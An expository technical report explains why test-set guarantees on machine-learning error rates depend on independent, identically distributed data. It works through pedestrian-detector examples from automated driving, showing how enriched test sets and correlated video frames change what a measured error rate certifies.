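# The i.i.d. assumption behind test-set guarantees, and what happens when rare critical cases are added to the test set

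## What a test score is supposed to say about a system in use

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Nobody can tell from its code how often it will go wrong, so its developers hold back some examples with known answers, run the finished model on them and count the mistakes. These examples form the test set, and the published accuracy of an image classifier or a driving system is usually measured this way. People who buy, use or regulate such a system want to know how often it will make mistakes in use. Statistical theory links the test result to that error rate if the test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that they are all drawn from the same distribution and that no example carries information about another. That distribution must also be the one the system will meet in use.

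Suppose a pedestrian detector, the part of an automated vehicle's software that finds people in camera images, misses 100 of the 10,000 pedestrians in its test set, or 1%. If the test set is a fair sample of pedestrians on the road, the detector will miss about 1% of them. If the sample isn't fair, the true rate may be much higher or lower, and we can't tell which from the test score alone.

### Empirical error and risk

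The detector's developers deal with three sets of data. The training data are images in which people have marked every pedestrian, and an algorithm adjusts the detector's parameters until its outputs mostly agree with the marks. The test data are other marked images not used in training. The operational data are the images the cameras will record once the vehicle is in service. These do not exist yet, and hardly anyone will label them when they do.

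Errors on the training data are a poor guide to errors on new data, and Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, shows why with an extreme case. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. It never errs on the training data, since the example most similar to each item is that item, but it usually does on new data. A test set avoids this problem only if it isn't used to choose the model. If a team dislikes its first model's test result, builds a second model and keeps whichever scores better, it has used the test data to choose. Seldin points out that the chosen model's test error is then a biased estimate, whatever the team calls the data.

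Counting mistakes takes a rule for what each mistake costs, the loss function. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. Costs can also differ: in Seldin's example of a fire alarm, a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 kroner and a false alarm costs a call-out at 2,000. For the detector, let the loss be 1 for each pedestrian it misses and 0 for each one it finds. The empirical error of a model h on a sample S of n items is its average loss on them:

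R̂(h, S) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ the correct answer, h(xᵢ) the model's output and ℓ the loss. For the detector, the sum is 100 and n is 10,000, which gives the 1%.

Risk needs one more idea. A distribution assigns a probability to everything that might turn up. For a card from a shuffled pack, each of the 52 cards gets 1/52. For pedestrians in front of a vehicle, it would include the probability that the next one is an adult on a sunlit crossing, or a child half hidden by a parked van, and so on through every possibility. The risk of h under a distribution P is the loss to expect on an item drawn from P:

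R(h, P) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)], for a pair (X, Y) drawn from P

E is the average over all possible pairs of input and correct answer, weighted by probability. When P describes how often the system will receive different inputs in use, it is called the operational distribution, or the operational profile in software reliability engineering. The risk under that P is the answer to the question about the road. Nobody can compute this risk directly, because nobody knows P, but developers can measure the empirical error.

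Safety engineers use "risk" differently. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) explains that safety practice multiplies exposure (how often a situation arises) by severity (how bad the outcome is), while standard machine-learning losses weigh every item equally. A missed pedestrian on a distant pavement and one just ahead of the bumper each add 1 to the sum above. Weights in the loss can account for severity, as with the fire alarm, but the two ideas are still distinct, so this report uses "risk" for the expected loss and "harm" for injury and death.

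A trained network that has stopped learning is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same output. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a study of machine-learned components for aircraft, therefore attributes the probability of failure to the inputs and calculates it as the total probability of those the model gets wrong. This means a failure rate depends on how often each input occurs as well as on the network. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, makes the same point about ordinary software. A program is less reliable for a user whose work often triggers one of its faults than for a user whose work rarely does, though both run identical code.

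### What "independent and identically distributed" means

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives an example of how a test set with the wrong class frequencies distorts the score. A classifier that tells dogs from cats gets 95% of cats right and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. The classifier is meant for use in Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about 3 to 4, and at that ratio its accuracy is 90.7%. The testers' results differ from this figure only because their test sets contain cats and dogs in different proportions from those in use.

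Items are identically distributed when they all come from the same distribution. *Lecture notes* (2026), a course text on learning theory, gives the counterexample of a collection of cat and dog pictures that also includes some toads. In road traffic, new kinds of object may appear after the test data were recorded. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which are missing from many detection data sets, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. Test images recorded before scooters appeared and camera images recorded afterward come from different distributions.

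Some outcomes in an i.i.d. sample can be much more likely than others. Throws of a loaded die, for example, are i.i.d. as long as it is the same die every time. Similarly, because city driving is mostly ordinary traffic, an i.i.d. sample of it contains very little else.

Two items are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Cards drawn from a pack without replacement are not independent, because drawing a king makes another king less likely. In machine learning, the plainest case of dependence is duplicated data. Video is full of near-duplicates, so three hundred consecutive images of one man in a dark coat are not three hundred separate pieces of evidence about men in dark coats. Items can also be dependent when each one comes from the right distribution. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) describes training snippets that each come from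 a different, randomly chosen driving scene, and test snippets that all come from one random scene. Each test snippet on its own is as good as a random draw, but the snippets are dependent because they share a scene.

With dependent data, Seldin notes, the empirical error may approach the risk more slowly than the theorems guarantee, or may never reach it. With data from another distribution, the empirical error approaches the risk under that distribution, not the risk in use. Collecting more of the same data then makes the estimate more misleading, because it looks more precise but still estimates the wrong quantity.

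These theorems go back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who announced their first results in 1968 and published them in full in 1971. They studied when observed frequencies come close to true probabilities for a whole class of events at once. Valiant (1984), working in computer science, studied in *A Theory of the Learnable* which concepts a machine can learn from examples in a reasonable number of steps. Blumer and colleagues (1989) then used Vapnik and Chervonenkis's methods to extend Valiant's model. In this tradition, the distribution can be anything and nobody needs to know it, provided that the examples and the later cases both come from it.

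### Perception components and the operational design domain

A perception component turns a vehicle's sensor readings into a description of its surroundings. The input is a large array of numbers, such as the pixel values of a camera image or the point cloud from a laser scanner. The output is also large. An object detector produces a list of boxes, each with a position and a class such as "pedestrian" or "lorry", while a segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. Other software uses this output to predict how things will move and plan a path. Abrecht and colleagues observe that there are too many possible mappings from such inputs to such outputs to analyse exhaustively, and that people mostly cannot interpret the features a network has learned. Evaluation therefore relies largely on statistical tests of a black box, so its conclusions depend heavily on the test set.

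Testers also have to decide what counts as one item. A camera may take ten images a second, so a person who crosses the road appears in dozens of them. Missing that person in one image and finding them in the next is a much smaller failure than missing them in every image. A miss rate per image differs from a miss rate per person encountered or per mile, and Zhao warns against treating such measures as interchangeable.

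Makers of automated vehicles specify the conditions each system is designed for, called its operational design domain (ODD). The usual definition, from the Society of Automotive Engineers standard J3016, includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as traffic and road features that must be present or absent. For example, an ODD might cover driving on city streets within a mapped area, by day or night, in dry weather or rain but not snow, at up to 60 km/h.

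This description sets a boundary but doesn't include how often the conditions inside it occur. A shuttle that carries commuters at eight in the morning and a taxi that works until the bars close can both stay inside this ODD, but they will meet drunk pedestrians at very different rates. Zhao therefore asks for probabilities over scenarios, routes, weather and traffic within the ODD, since a list of possible scenarios is not enough for a reliability claim. Pai counts a careful account of input frequencies among the key requirements for defining the ODD. Wiesbrock finds that the usual ODD descriptions lack frequencies and proposes a method for adding them. The omission matters in practice because one established method, combinatorial testing, covers an ODD by testing roughly equal numbers of each combination of conditions, so rain at midnight gets about as many test images as a clear noon,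 whatever the local climate.

Even if an ODD gave the frequency of each condition it lists, it would not give the distribution of the network's inputs. An ODD describes the world in words such as rain, dusk and cyclist, whereas the network receives pixels. Abrecht and colleagues therefore separate the distribution over the ODD from the distribution of sensor data. An ageing camera shifts the pixels even if the streets stay the same. No verbal description can specify individual pixel patterns. Engineers can sample from the operational distribution by driving, and they can model it coarsely, but they cannot write it down in full.

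### Why engineers put dangerous scenes in test sets

Almost everything in a random sample of driving recordings is uneventful, even though random sampling seems the natural way to get a representative test set. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe *WOD-E2E*, a data set from the robotaxi company Waymo. They tried their search for unusual scenes on 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers then kept about 30% of that, which left 0.03% of the driving. The published set has 4,021 segments, 1,505 of them for testing, and includes construction zones, vehicles cutting in, and animals or furniture on the road. They built it because existing data sets for this kind of system consist mainly of ordinary driving and do not expose a system to the range of things that can happen.

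*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a similar collection of 1,000 nine-second scenes, with 400 set aside for testing. Some scenes, such as accidents and road closures, are included because they are hard. Others, such as night driving, overtaking and lane changes, are included only because they are rare in nuScenes, the established driving data set that served as the reference, where 88% of scenes take place in daytime. Rare scenes are therefore not always dangerous. A critical case is a rare situation in which a perception error could lead to serious harm, such as a child running out between parked cars or a person lying in the road.

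The argument for adding critical cases is strong. A situation that involves one pedestrian in 100,000 will probably not occur in a random test set of 10,000 pedestrians. Abrecht and colleagues point out that rare, severe events can matter as much for safety as frequent, less severe ones, and that an average over mostly ordinary data can hide a network's weaknesses. They conclude that a thorough safety evaluation may need test sets that are not i.i.d. samples of the domain.

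Such a test set is good for finding faults, which Zhao distinguishes from acceptance testing, where the aim is to estimate how often the system will fail in service. Removing many faults can do little to lower the failure rate. In an old study of nine large IBM software products that Zhao recounts, about a third of the observed faults were so rare that each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of them would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would lower it by 0.2.

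An enriched test set is one to which engineers have added critical cases beyond their share in operation. Suppose they chose 2,000 of the detector's 10,000 test pedestrians because they are hard to see. The 1% then estimates the risk under a mix in which one pedestrian in five is such a case, and probably no road has that mix. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) states that its bounds still hold with designed test cases, but for the distribution that the design procedure produces and not for the operational one. Whether the detector will do better or worse than 1% on the road depends on how much more often it misses the chosen pedestrians than the others, and on how often people like them step in front of the vehicle. Testers can work out the miss rates from the test results, but they need another source for how often such people appear.

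## How the guarantee is derived, and which data it needs to be i.i.d.

The average of many independent losses is rarely far from its expected value, and Hoeffding's inequality (1963) bounds the probability that it is. We can use this to turn a test score into an upper bound on the risk. The inequality also gives bounds based on training errors, but these need different assumptions about the data, and the classical bounds are useless for large neural networks.

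### The test-set bound

Suppose developers test a finished model h on n items. The loss on item i is Zᵢ, which lies between 0 and 1. The average of these losses is R̂, and the risk of h under the operational distribution P is R. By chance, a test set may contain too few of the items that h gets wrong, which makes R̂ lower than R. We want to know how often R̂ is lower than R by at least ε.

For any positive number s, the shortfall R − R̂ reaches ε exactly when exp(s · Σ(R − Zᵢ)) reaches exp(snε). By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with a probability of at most its expected value divided by that level. Hence

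Pr(R − R̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−snε) · E[exp(s · Σ(R − Zᵢ))]

The next step requires independence. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and for independent factors the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values. The last term therefore splits into n factors, E[exp(s(R − Zᵢ))], one for each test item. This step doesn't work for dependent items. If the test set were 10,000 copies of one image, R̂ would be either 0 or 1, and the extra copies would add no information.

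If item i comes from P, its expected loss is R, so R − Zᵢ is zero on average. Hoeffding's lemma then shows that the factor for item i is at most exp(s²/8), however the loss is otherwise distributed. If the item comes from another distribution, its expected loss is generally not R, and the lemma no longer applies.

Multiplying the n factors gives exp(ns²/8 − snε). This is smallest at s = 4ε, which leaves

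Pr(R − R̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Now set the right-hand side equal to a small probability δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Independence makes the sample average concentrate around some value. Identical distribution, with P as the shared distribution, makes that value the risk in use.

For the pedestrian detector with 100 misses among 10,000 pedestrians, take δ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the margin is √(3.0/20,000), or 0.0122. We can be 95% confident that the detector misses fewer than about 2.2% of pedestrians on the road. Halving the margin would take four times as many test pedestrians.

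The 95% is a probability over random draws of the test set. If a thousand developers each test a detector this way, we should expect at most about fifty of them to get a limit below their detector's true risk, and those developers can't tell from their own results that this has happened.

The formula also works for losses other than 0 or 1, such as the share of an image's pixels that a network labels wrongly. If the loss has a maximum B above 1, the margin is B times as wide, so weighting errors by severity can widen it considerably. For the fire alarm, where each missed fire costs 3,000,000 kroner, a test on 10,000 cases leaves a margin of about 37,000 kroner per case, more than eighteen times the cost of a false alarm.

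### The exact binomial limit

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the losses, so its bound has to hold even for the most variable case, a model that is wrong half the time. In that case, the loss on one item has a standard deviation of 0.5. For a detector that misses 1% of pedestrians, the standard deviation is only about 0.1, so the 2.2% is much larger than necessary.

When each item is either right or wrong, we can calculate the limit exactly. The number of errors behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, which means that it has a binomial distribution. If the true error rate is p, the probability of k errors or fewer is

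Bin(k; n, p) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The upper limit is the largest p for which this probability is still at least δ. For 100 misses in 10,000 it is 1.18%. At a true rate of 1.18%, only one test set in twenty would contain 100 misses or fewer, and at higher rates even fewer would.

Clopper and Pearson published this limit in 1934. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls it essentially perfectly tight, because for any classifier whose true error rate is large enough, the limit fails on a fraction δ of test sets and no less. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) restates his theorem and attributes the tightness to inverting the binomial tail itself, which computers now do easily, rather than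 an approximation. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends the exact limit whenever losses are 0 or 1. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…*, apply the same calculation to fatal accidents per kilometre.

Many people instead assume the measured error rate follows a bell curve and add two standard deviations to it. Langford objects that the binomial distribution looks least like a bell curve when errors are rare, as they are for a good classifier. If a classifier makes no errors on its test set, the bell-curve interval has zero width however small the test set, which is dangerous in safety work because it puts the upper bound on the error rate at zero.

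There is also a compromise that keeps a formula. Langford derives a version in which the margin depends on the error rate as well as on n, using the relative entropy between the measured and the true rate:

kl(q‖p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The limit is the largest p for which kl(R̂‖p) is at most ln(1/δ)/n. For the detector, this is 1.26%, close to the exact figure. Much recent work on neural networks uses this version.

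### Bounds from the training data

Test examples need labels and can't be used to improve the model. Langford points out that for some combinations of algorithm and problem, training on the withheld examples would have cut the error rate from 0.5 to 0. It would be better to train on all the examples and calculate a limit on the error rate from the training errors.

The test-set bound doesn't hold for error measured on the training items, because the training algorithm picked the model for its low error on them. If a thousand people each toss a fair coin ten times, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets ten heads, but only about a 0.1% chance that a particular person picked in advance does. A model selected for its training score is like the person with ten heads, so we can't judge it as though we had picked it beforehand.

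The remedy is to demand that the bound hold for every model the algorithm might have picked. Suppose there are M of them, and someone lists them before collecting the data. For any single model on the list, the probability that its training error falls short of its risk by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to at least one model is no greater than the sum of the M separate probabilities, or M · exp(−2nε²). This is the union bound. Setting it equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all M models at once,

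R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The statement holds for all the models, so it holds for whichever one the algorithm picks. Here R̂ is the error on the training data, so the training data now have to be i.i.d. draws from the operational distribution.

Choosing the best of M models widens the margin little at first, because the margin depends on the logarithm of M. With 10,000 test items, the margin is 1.2 percentage points for one model, 2.2 points for the best of a thousand, and 2.9 points for the best of a million. The same calculation applies when a team picks among a thousand finished models by their test scores.

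The M models don't have to share the allowance for failure equally. Langford's version, the Occam's razor bound, gives each model a weight P(h), fixed before anyone sees the training data, with weights that add up to at most 1. The formula then uses ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln M. In his example, a classifier that always predicts "no rain" is wrong on 38 days out of 100. If those days are test data, the true error rate is between 0.30 and 0.47, at 90% confidence. If they are training data and the classifier had a weight of 0.1, the range widens to 0.26 to 0.51.

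Most model classes have adjustable real-valued parameters and so contain infinitely many models, which makes ln M infinite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by counting behaviours. Two classifiers that give the same answers on every item in a sample might as well be one classifier as far as that sample is concerned. Their measure of a class, now called the VC dimension d, is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign two labels in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane, d is 3, because a line can separate three points (not in a row) in all eight ways but can't do this for any four. In one common form, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h in the class,

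R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((8d · ln(2en/d) + 8 · ln(4/δ)) / n)

where e is 2.718… and n is at least d/2. Straight lines and 10,000 examples give a margin of 0.16, which is wide but usable.

### Why these bounds fail for large networks

Take a small network with one million parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, and one million training images. The network has 2 to the power of 32,000,000 possible settings. The logarithm of that is about 22.2 million, and the margin is

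√(22,200,000 / 2,000,000) ≈ 3.3

An error rate can't be higher than 1, so a limit of 3.3 holds for every network, even one that is always wrong. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. Reducing the margin to 1 would take about 11 million images, and reducing it to one percentage point would take 111 billion. ResNet-50, an ordinary image-recognition network, has 25.6 million parameters, so its margin with a million images is nearly 17.

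The VC bound doesn't help. With a million parameters and a million images, it would give a margin of 3.7 even if the VC dimension were no larger than the number of parameters. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, describe VC bounds for deep networks as either vacuous or impossible to compute. They also tried two other bounds on a network trained to sort CIFAR-10's small images into ten classes. One, based on the size of the network's weights, came to 3.8 × 10²¹ percent. The other, based on dividing up the input space, came to 90.6%, while random guessing gives an error of 90%.

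This network had a test error of only 5.84%, so a vacuous bound is not evidence that a network is bad. The bound is so large because it must hold for every setting of the parameters, including those that memorise the training images and fail on everything else. Training evidently tends not to produce such settings, but a count of settings can't reflect that.

### What tighter bounds have achieved

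Two ideas have brought training-set bounds for deep networks below 100%. The simpler one is compression. If a network fits into a file of b bits, we can give it a weight of 2 to the power of −b in the Occam's razor bound, and b · ln 2 replaces ln M. The million-parameter network needs 32 million bits uncompressed. If we compressed it to a few hundred bits without losing much accuracy, its margin would be a few percentage points or less, even with far fewer images.

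The other idea, called PAC-Bayes, certifies a random mixture of networks. Someone fixes a distribution P₀ over networks before seeing the training data, and training produces a new distribution Q, usually by adding noise to the weights of a trained network. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average risk of a network drawn from Q is at most

average training error + √((KL(Q‖P₀) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

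KL(Q‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the distribution. If good networks occupy a broad region, the noise barely hurts performance and KL stays small. But the certificate applies to the noisy network, and the vehicle would run the network without noise.

*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects the results so far. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a bound of about 17% in 2017 for a network with a test error of about 2.5%. By 2021, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had a bound of 2.3% for a test error of 1.4%. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, the best bound fell from about 58% in 2022 to 17.4% in February 2026 (Bazinet and colleagues), and then to 12.4% in October 2026 (Göring and colleagues) for a network with a test error of 4.3%. CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, now has a bound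 of 44.6% for a test error of 19.4%.

This is real progress, but much of it comes from using held-out data again. The network can be wrong only where a simpler stand-in is wrong or where the two disagree, so Bazinet and colleagues bound the stand-in's risk and add the rate of disagreement, which they measure on unlabelled images kept out of training. Their 17.4% is a test-set bound, because they trained the stand-in on a random part of the data and tested it on the rest. Their best result from a true training-set bound is 28%, and even that stand-in was first trained on 60 or 70% of the data, with the bound calculated separately.

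Göring and colleagues also test on withheld data. They split the training set into five parts and train a network on four of them. They use the fifth to measure how often a nearest-neighbour classifier, working from the network's last hidden layer, gets the label wrong, and how often it disagrees with the network. They then measure how often this network disagrees with the one trained on all five parts on the standard test pictures, without using the labels. The 12.4% is the sum of these three rates and their margins.

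An ordinary test-set bound is much tighter than a training-set bound. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, and an error rate of 4.3% on them gives an exact binomial upper limit of about 4.7% on the true error rate, provided that nobody used those pictures to choose the network. Training-set bounds for deep networks are mainly useful for explaining why training works. Anyone who can get a few thousand fresh labels can certify a finished model without one.

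Results for language models follow the same pattern. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits on the loss of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. The measured loss is 7.37 bits, and random guessing scores 15.62. With 32,000 calibration examples instead of 200,000, the bound rises to about 20 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than random guessing.

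Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, come much closer, with guaranteed accuracies within 6 to 11% of the measured ones for models with billions of parameters. They can do this largely because the base model exists before the fine-tuning data do, so they have to describe only the change that fine-tuning makes, which they compress to about 1/15,000 of its usual size. The guarantee therefore covers fine-tuning on particular kinds of task, such as mathematics and programming, and depends on the prompts being i.i.d.

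### Which data have to be i.i.d.

People often say that the training, test and operational data must all be i.i.d. Neither bound requires this.

| | Training data | Test data | Data in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-set bound | i.i.d. from the operational distribution | Not needed | From the same distribution as the training data |
| Test-set bound | Anything | i.i.d. from the operational distribution, and unseen until the model is final | From the same distribution as the test data |

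The derivation of the test-set bound doesn't use the training data. It starts from a finished model and is about how that model's losses on the test items behave. Developers may have trained the model on simulated images, on recordings from another country, or on a thousand copies of one rare scene, or they may have written it by hand. Poor training data will usually give the model a high risk, which the test will then show, but the bound is just as valid.

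Göring and colleagues, for example, took DINOv2, a general-purpose image network that other researchers had trained on other pictures, and left it unchanged. They built a nearest-neighbour classifier on top of it from part of CIFAR-10 and tested the classifier on about 10,000 remaining pictures. It got 0.9% of them wrong, and the guaranteed limit on its error rate was 1.4%. Zhu and colleagues find the same in their setting. If the evaluation data played no part in choosing the model, the term for the model's complexity drops out and only a Hoeffding margin remains, so the network's size doesn't affect the margin.

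The limit applies to the distribution that supplied the test items. With DINOv2's features, Göring and colleagues obtain a limit of 23.1% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 43.0% on ImageNet-V2, a later collection with the same classes. They calculated the second limit from labelled ImageNet-V2 pictures, so there is no shift between the data they tested on and the data the limit is for, although they present it as a certificate under distribution shift. The second limit also has a wider margin, 5.5 points against 2.2, which i.i.d. theory can explain by the small test set. ImageNet-V2 has only 10,000 pictures, of which a fifth, or 2,000, are used for the test, and their formula gives 5.5 points at that size and error rate. They attribute the wider margin to the harder setting instead.

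For driving, this means that engineers can add any number of critical cases to the training data without invalidating a test-set bound. If children half hidden by parked vans are rare in the recordings, a team can stage hundreds of such scenes and train on them. Adding staged scenes to the test set, however, changes the distribution for which the bound holds. With a training-set bound, adding them to the training data already has this effect.

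The data in use don't have to be independent either. Risk is the expected loss on one input from P, and the expected share of mistakes over a month is the same whether the mistakes are spread out or clustered. In practice they will cluster, because a vehicle in fog may miss one pedestrian after another. A limit on the average miss rate therefore doesn't limit the miss rate in the worst hour.

The last condition is that the model must be final before anyone involved sees the test data. In Langford's setup, a learner who wants to convince a verifier commits to a classifier, the verifier then draws fresh examples, and they calculate the bound afterward. If the learner has seen the examples first, even indirectly through earlier test scores or closely similar training images, the losses are no longer independent draws with expected value R. Langford also notes that independent sampling is the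 only assumption in his model that nobody can verify, and the rest of the model depends on it.

Any change after the test produces a new model, which the old limit does not cover. This is a problem for vehicle manufacturers, who compress networks to fit the onboard computer and update them later. Bazinet and colleagues avoid a full retest by using the fact that the new version's risk is at most the old version's risk plus the rate at which the two disagree. Measuring disagreement takes no labels. For two language models with parameters reduced to 4 bits each, they obtained a limit of about 2% on this extra risk. An extra 2% would be far too much for a detector with a limit of 1.2%, but a small update may change fewer outputs. The unlabelled images used to measure disagreement must again be i.i.d. draws from the operational distribution, and neither version may have been trained or adjusted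 on them.

### What weaker assumptions can support

Real data are seldom exactly i.i.d., but several results hold under weaker assumptions. In exchange, each gives either a wider margin or a limit on a different quantity.

Items are exchangeable if every order of them is equally probable. All i.i.d. items are exchangeable, but so are cards from a shuffled pack, which are not independent. Suppose a fleet has recorded 40,000 pedestrians and annotators label 10,000 of them at random. Nobody is labelled twice, so each draw changes who is left and the draws are not independent. Hoeffding showed that his inequality still holds in this case. Serfling (1974) proved a sharper one, in which the margin shrinks as the sample takes up more of the collection. It multiplies the margin by √(1 − (n − 1)/N), where N is the size of the collection, and so reduces the 1.22 points to 1.06. Bardenet and Maillard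 (2013), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, improved on Serfling's inequality and added a version that accounts for how much the items vary. All of these limits apply only to the 40,000 recorded pedestrians, who may not resemble the people the fleet will meet next year.

When there is no finite collection, exchangeability alone is not enough. For example, in a city where one day in ten is foggy all day, a detector that misses 1% of pedestrians on clear days and 31% on foggy ones has a risk of 4%. Its developers pick a day at random and record all 10,000 test pedestrians on it. The order of the pedestrians carries no information, so they are exchangeable, and each one is a fair draw from the operational distribution. But nine times out of ten the day is clear, the measured rate is about 1%, and the 95% limit is about 2.2%, well below the true 4%. The limit therefore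 fails in nine tests out of ten, when it should fail in at most one in twenty. The developers have measured the miss rate for that day, which is a good prediction for the next pedestrian on the same day but a poor one for the year.

Dependence weakens the guarantee less if it fades with distance or time. Langford says that in weather forecasting, independence is a reasonable approximation for well-separated days, and Gottschalk and colleagues assume that little correlation remains between camera images after ten metres of driving. Suppose the 10,000 pedestrians come in 500 groups of 20, with similar people in each group but enough distance between groups to make the groups independent. The average loss within a group still lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the 500 group averages, however strongly the members of a group depend on each other. The margin is now 5.5 points,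 the same as for 500 independent pedestrians, and the limit rises from 2.2% to 6.5%. If some dependence between groups remains, theorems for mixing sequences add a correction to δ. When dependence fades more slowly, the gaps between groups must be larger, which leaves fewer groups.

We can also drop independence entirely and get a weaker guarantee from Azuma's inequality, an extension of Hoeffding's. It compares each loss with its expected value given everything that came before it. The average loss stays close to the average of these expected values, with the same margin as in Hoeffding's inequality. On the foggy day, the expected value at each moment is 31%, and the test measures it accurately. The theorem doesn't require fog to be as common in the test as on the road, so it doesn't limit the risk over the year.

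Finally, items may be independent but come from different distributions. Hoeffding's proof hardly changes. If item i comes from a distribution Pᵢ, replace R in its factor by the risk under Pᵢ. Each difference is again zero on average, each factor is again at most exp(s²/8), and with probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/n) · Σ R(h, Pᵢ) ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The margin is the same as in the i.i.d. case, but the quantity on the left is now the average of the risks under the n distributions. The exact binomial limit also holds in this example because, for a given average error rate, the total number of errors varies less when items have unequal error rates.

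Suppose the engineers who enriched the detector's test set drew the 2,000 hard-to-see pedestrians at random from a collection of such people, and the other 8,000 at random from the road. The test still supports a limit of 2.2%, or 1.2% with the binomial calculation, but only for the test's mix of pedestrians. If the engineers chose the 2,000 individually, the test doesn't support the limit even for that mix, because the chosen images are not a random sample from any distribution. The test then shows how the detector does on those 2,000 people and gives no statistical basis for extending the result to others.

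Some theorists have tried to do without any assumption about how the data arose. Kawaguchi, Bengio and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization in Machine Learning via Analytical Learning Theory*, prove a bound that holds for any data set at all:

R ≤ R̂ + V · D

V measures how sharply the loss varies from one input to another, and D, the discrepancy, measures how badly the data set represents the true distribution. D is the largest difference, over a family of boxes, between the share of the data in a box and the probability of that box. The theorem is sound, and it makes explicit how an unrepresentative data set weakens the guarantee. But calculating D requires knowing the operational distribution, and Kawaguchi and colleagues assume i.i.d. data again to put a general limit on it. In *Reasoning with random sets*, Cuzzolin (2024) proposes a research programme based on a weaker assumption, that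 the training and test distributions may differ but belong to a common family. Applying such a theory would still require showing that the road's distribution belongs to that family.

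## How recorded driving data depart from i.i.d. sampling

Recorded driving data usually fail both parts of the i.i.d. condition, even when nobody has deliberately added dangerous scenes. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) note that either part can fail and that most real-world data do not fully satisfy the assumption. Test items can depend on each other and on the training data, and their distribution can differ from the one the system encounters in use.

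### Neighbouring frames and the effective sample size

Vehicles record driving data as sequences of frames. The nuScenes data set, for example, contains about 1,000 drives of roughly 20 seconds each in Boston and Singapore, with labelled frames half a second apart. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, point out that consecutive frames show the same objects from nearly the same position. So each extra frame adds little evidence.

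Survey statisticians have the same problem when they question several people in one household. Suppose a test set has n items in groups of m. The losses on any two items in a group have correlation ρ, and different groups are independent. If the loss on one item has variance σ², the sum over a group has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², because the group contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs and each adds ρσ². There are n/m groups, so the average loss on the whole test set has variance

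(σ²/n) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With n independent items it would be σ²/n. The clustered test set is therefore about as informative as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent items, which is its effective sample size. Statisticians call the divisor the design effect, after Kish's work on surveys (1965). *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to classifiers tested on several texts by the same person. A design effect of 1.5 widens the confidence interval by about 22%.

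Suppose the pedestrian detector's misses have a correlation of 0.2 within each of the 500 groups of 20 that make up its 10,000 test pedestrians. The design effect is then 4.8 and the effective sample size is 2,083. With 1% of pedestrians missed, the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 1.18% to about 1.45%. If the detector always finds or misses a whole group together, the correlation is 1, the effective sample size is 500 and the limit is 2.1%. Hoeffding's inequality gave 6.5% for the same groups because it allows for any correlation and for much more variable losses. The 1.45% is only approximate because, as Noonan (2026) warns in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, an effective sample size matches the variance but can't simply replace n in an exact guarantee.

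Extra frames from the same drives soon add little. With 500 groups and ρ at 0.2, the effective size stays below 500/0.2, or 2,500, however many items each group contains. *More Camera Frames, Better Driving?* (2026) similarly assumes that training data from a fixed set of scenes hold a limited amount of information relevant to driving, which denser sampling increasingly repeats.

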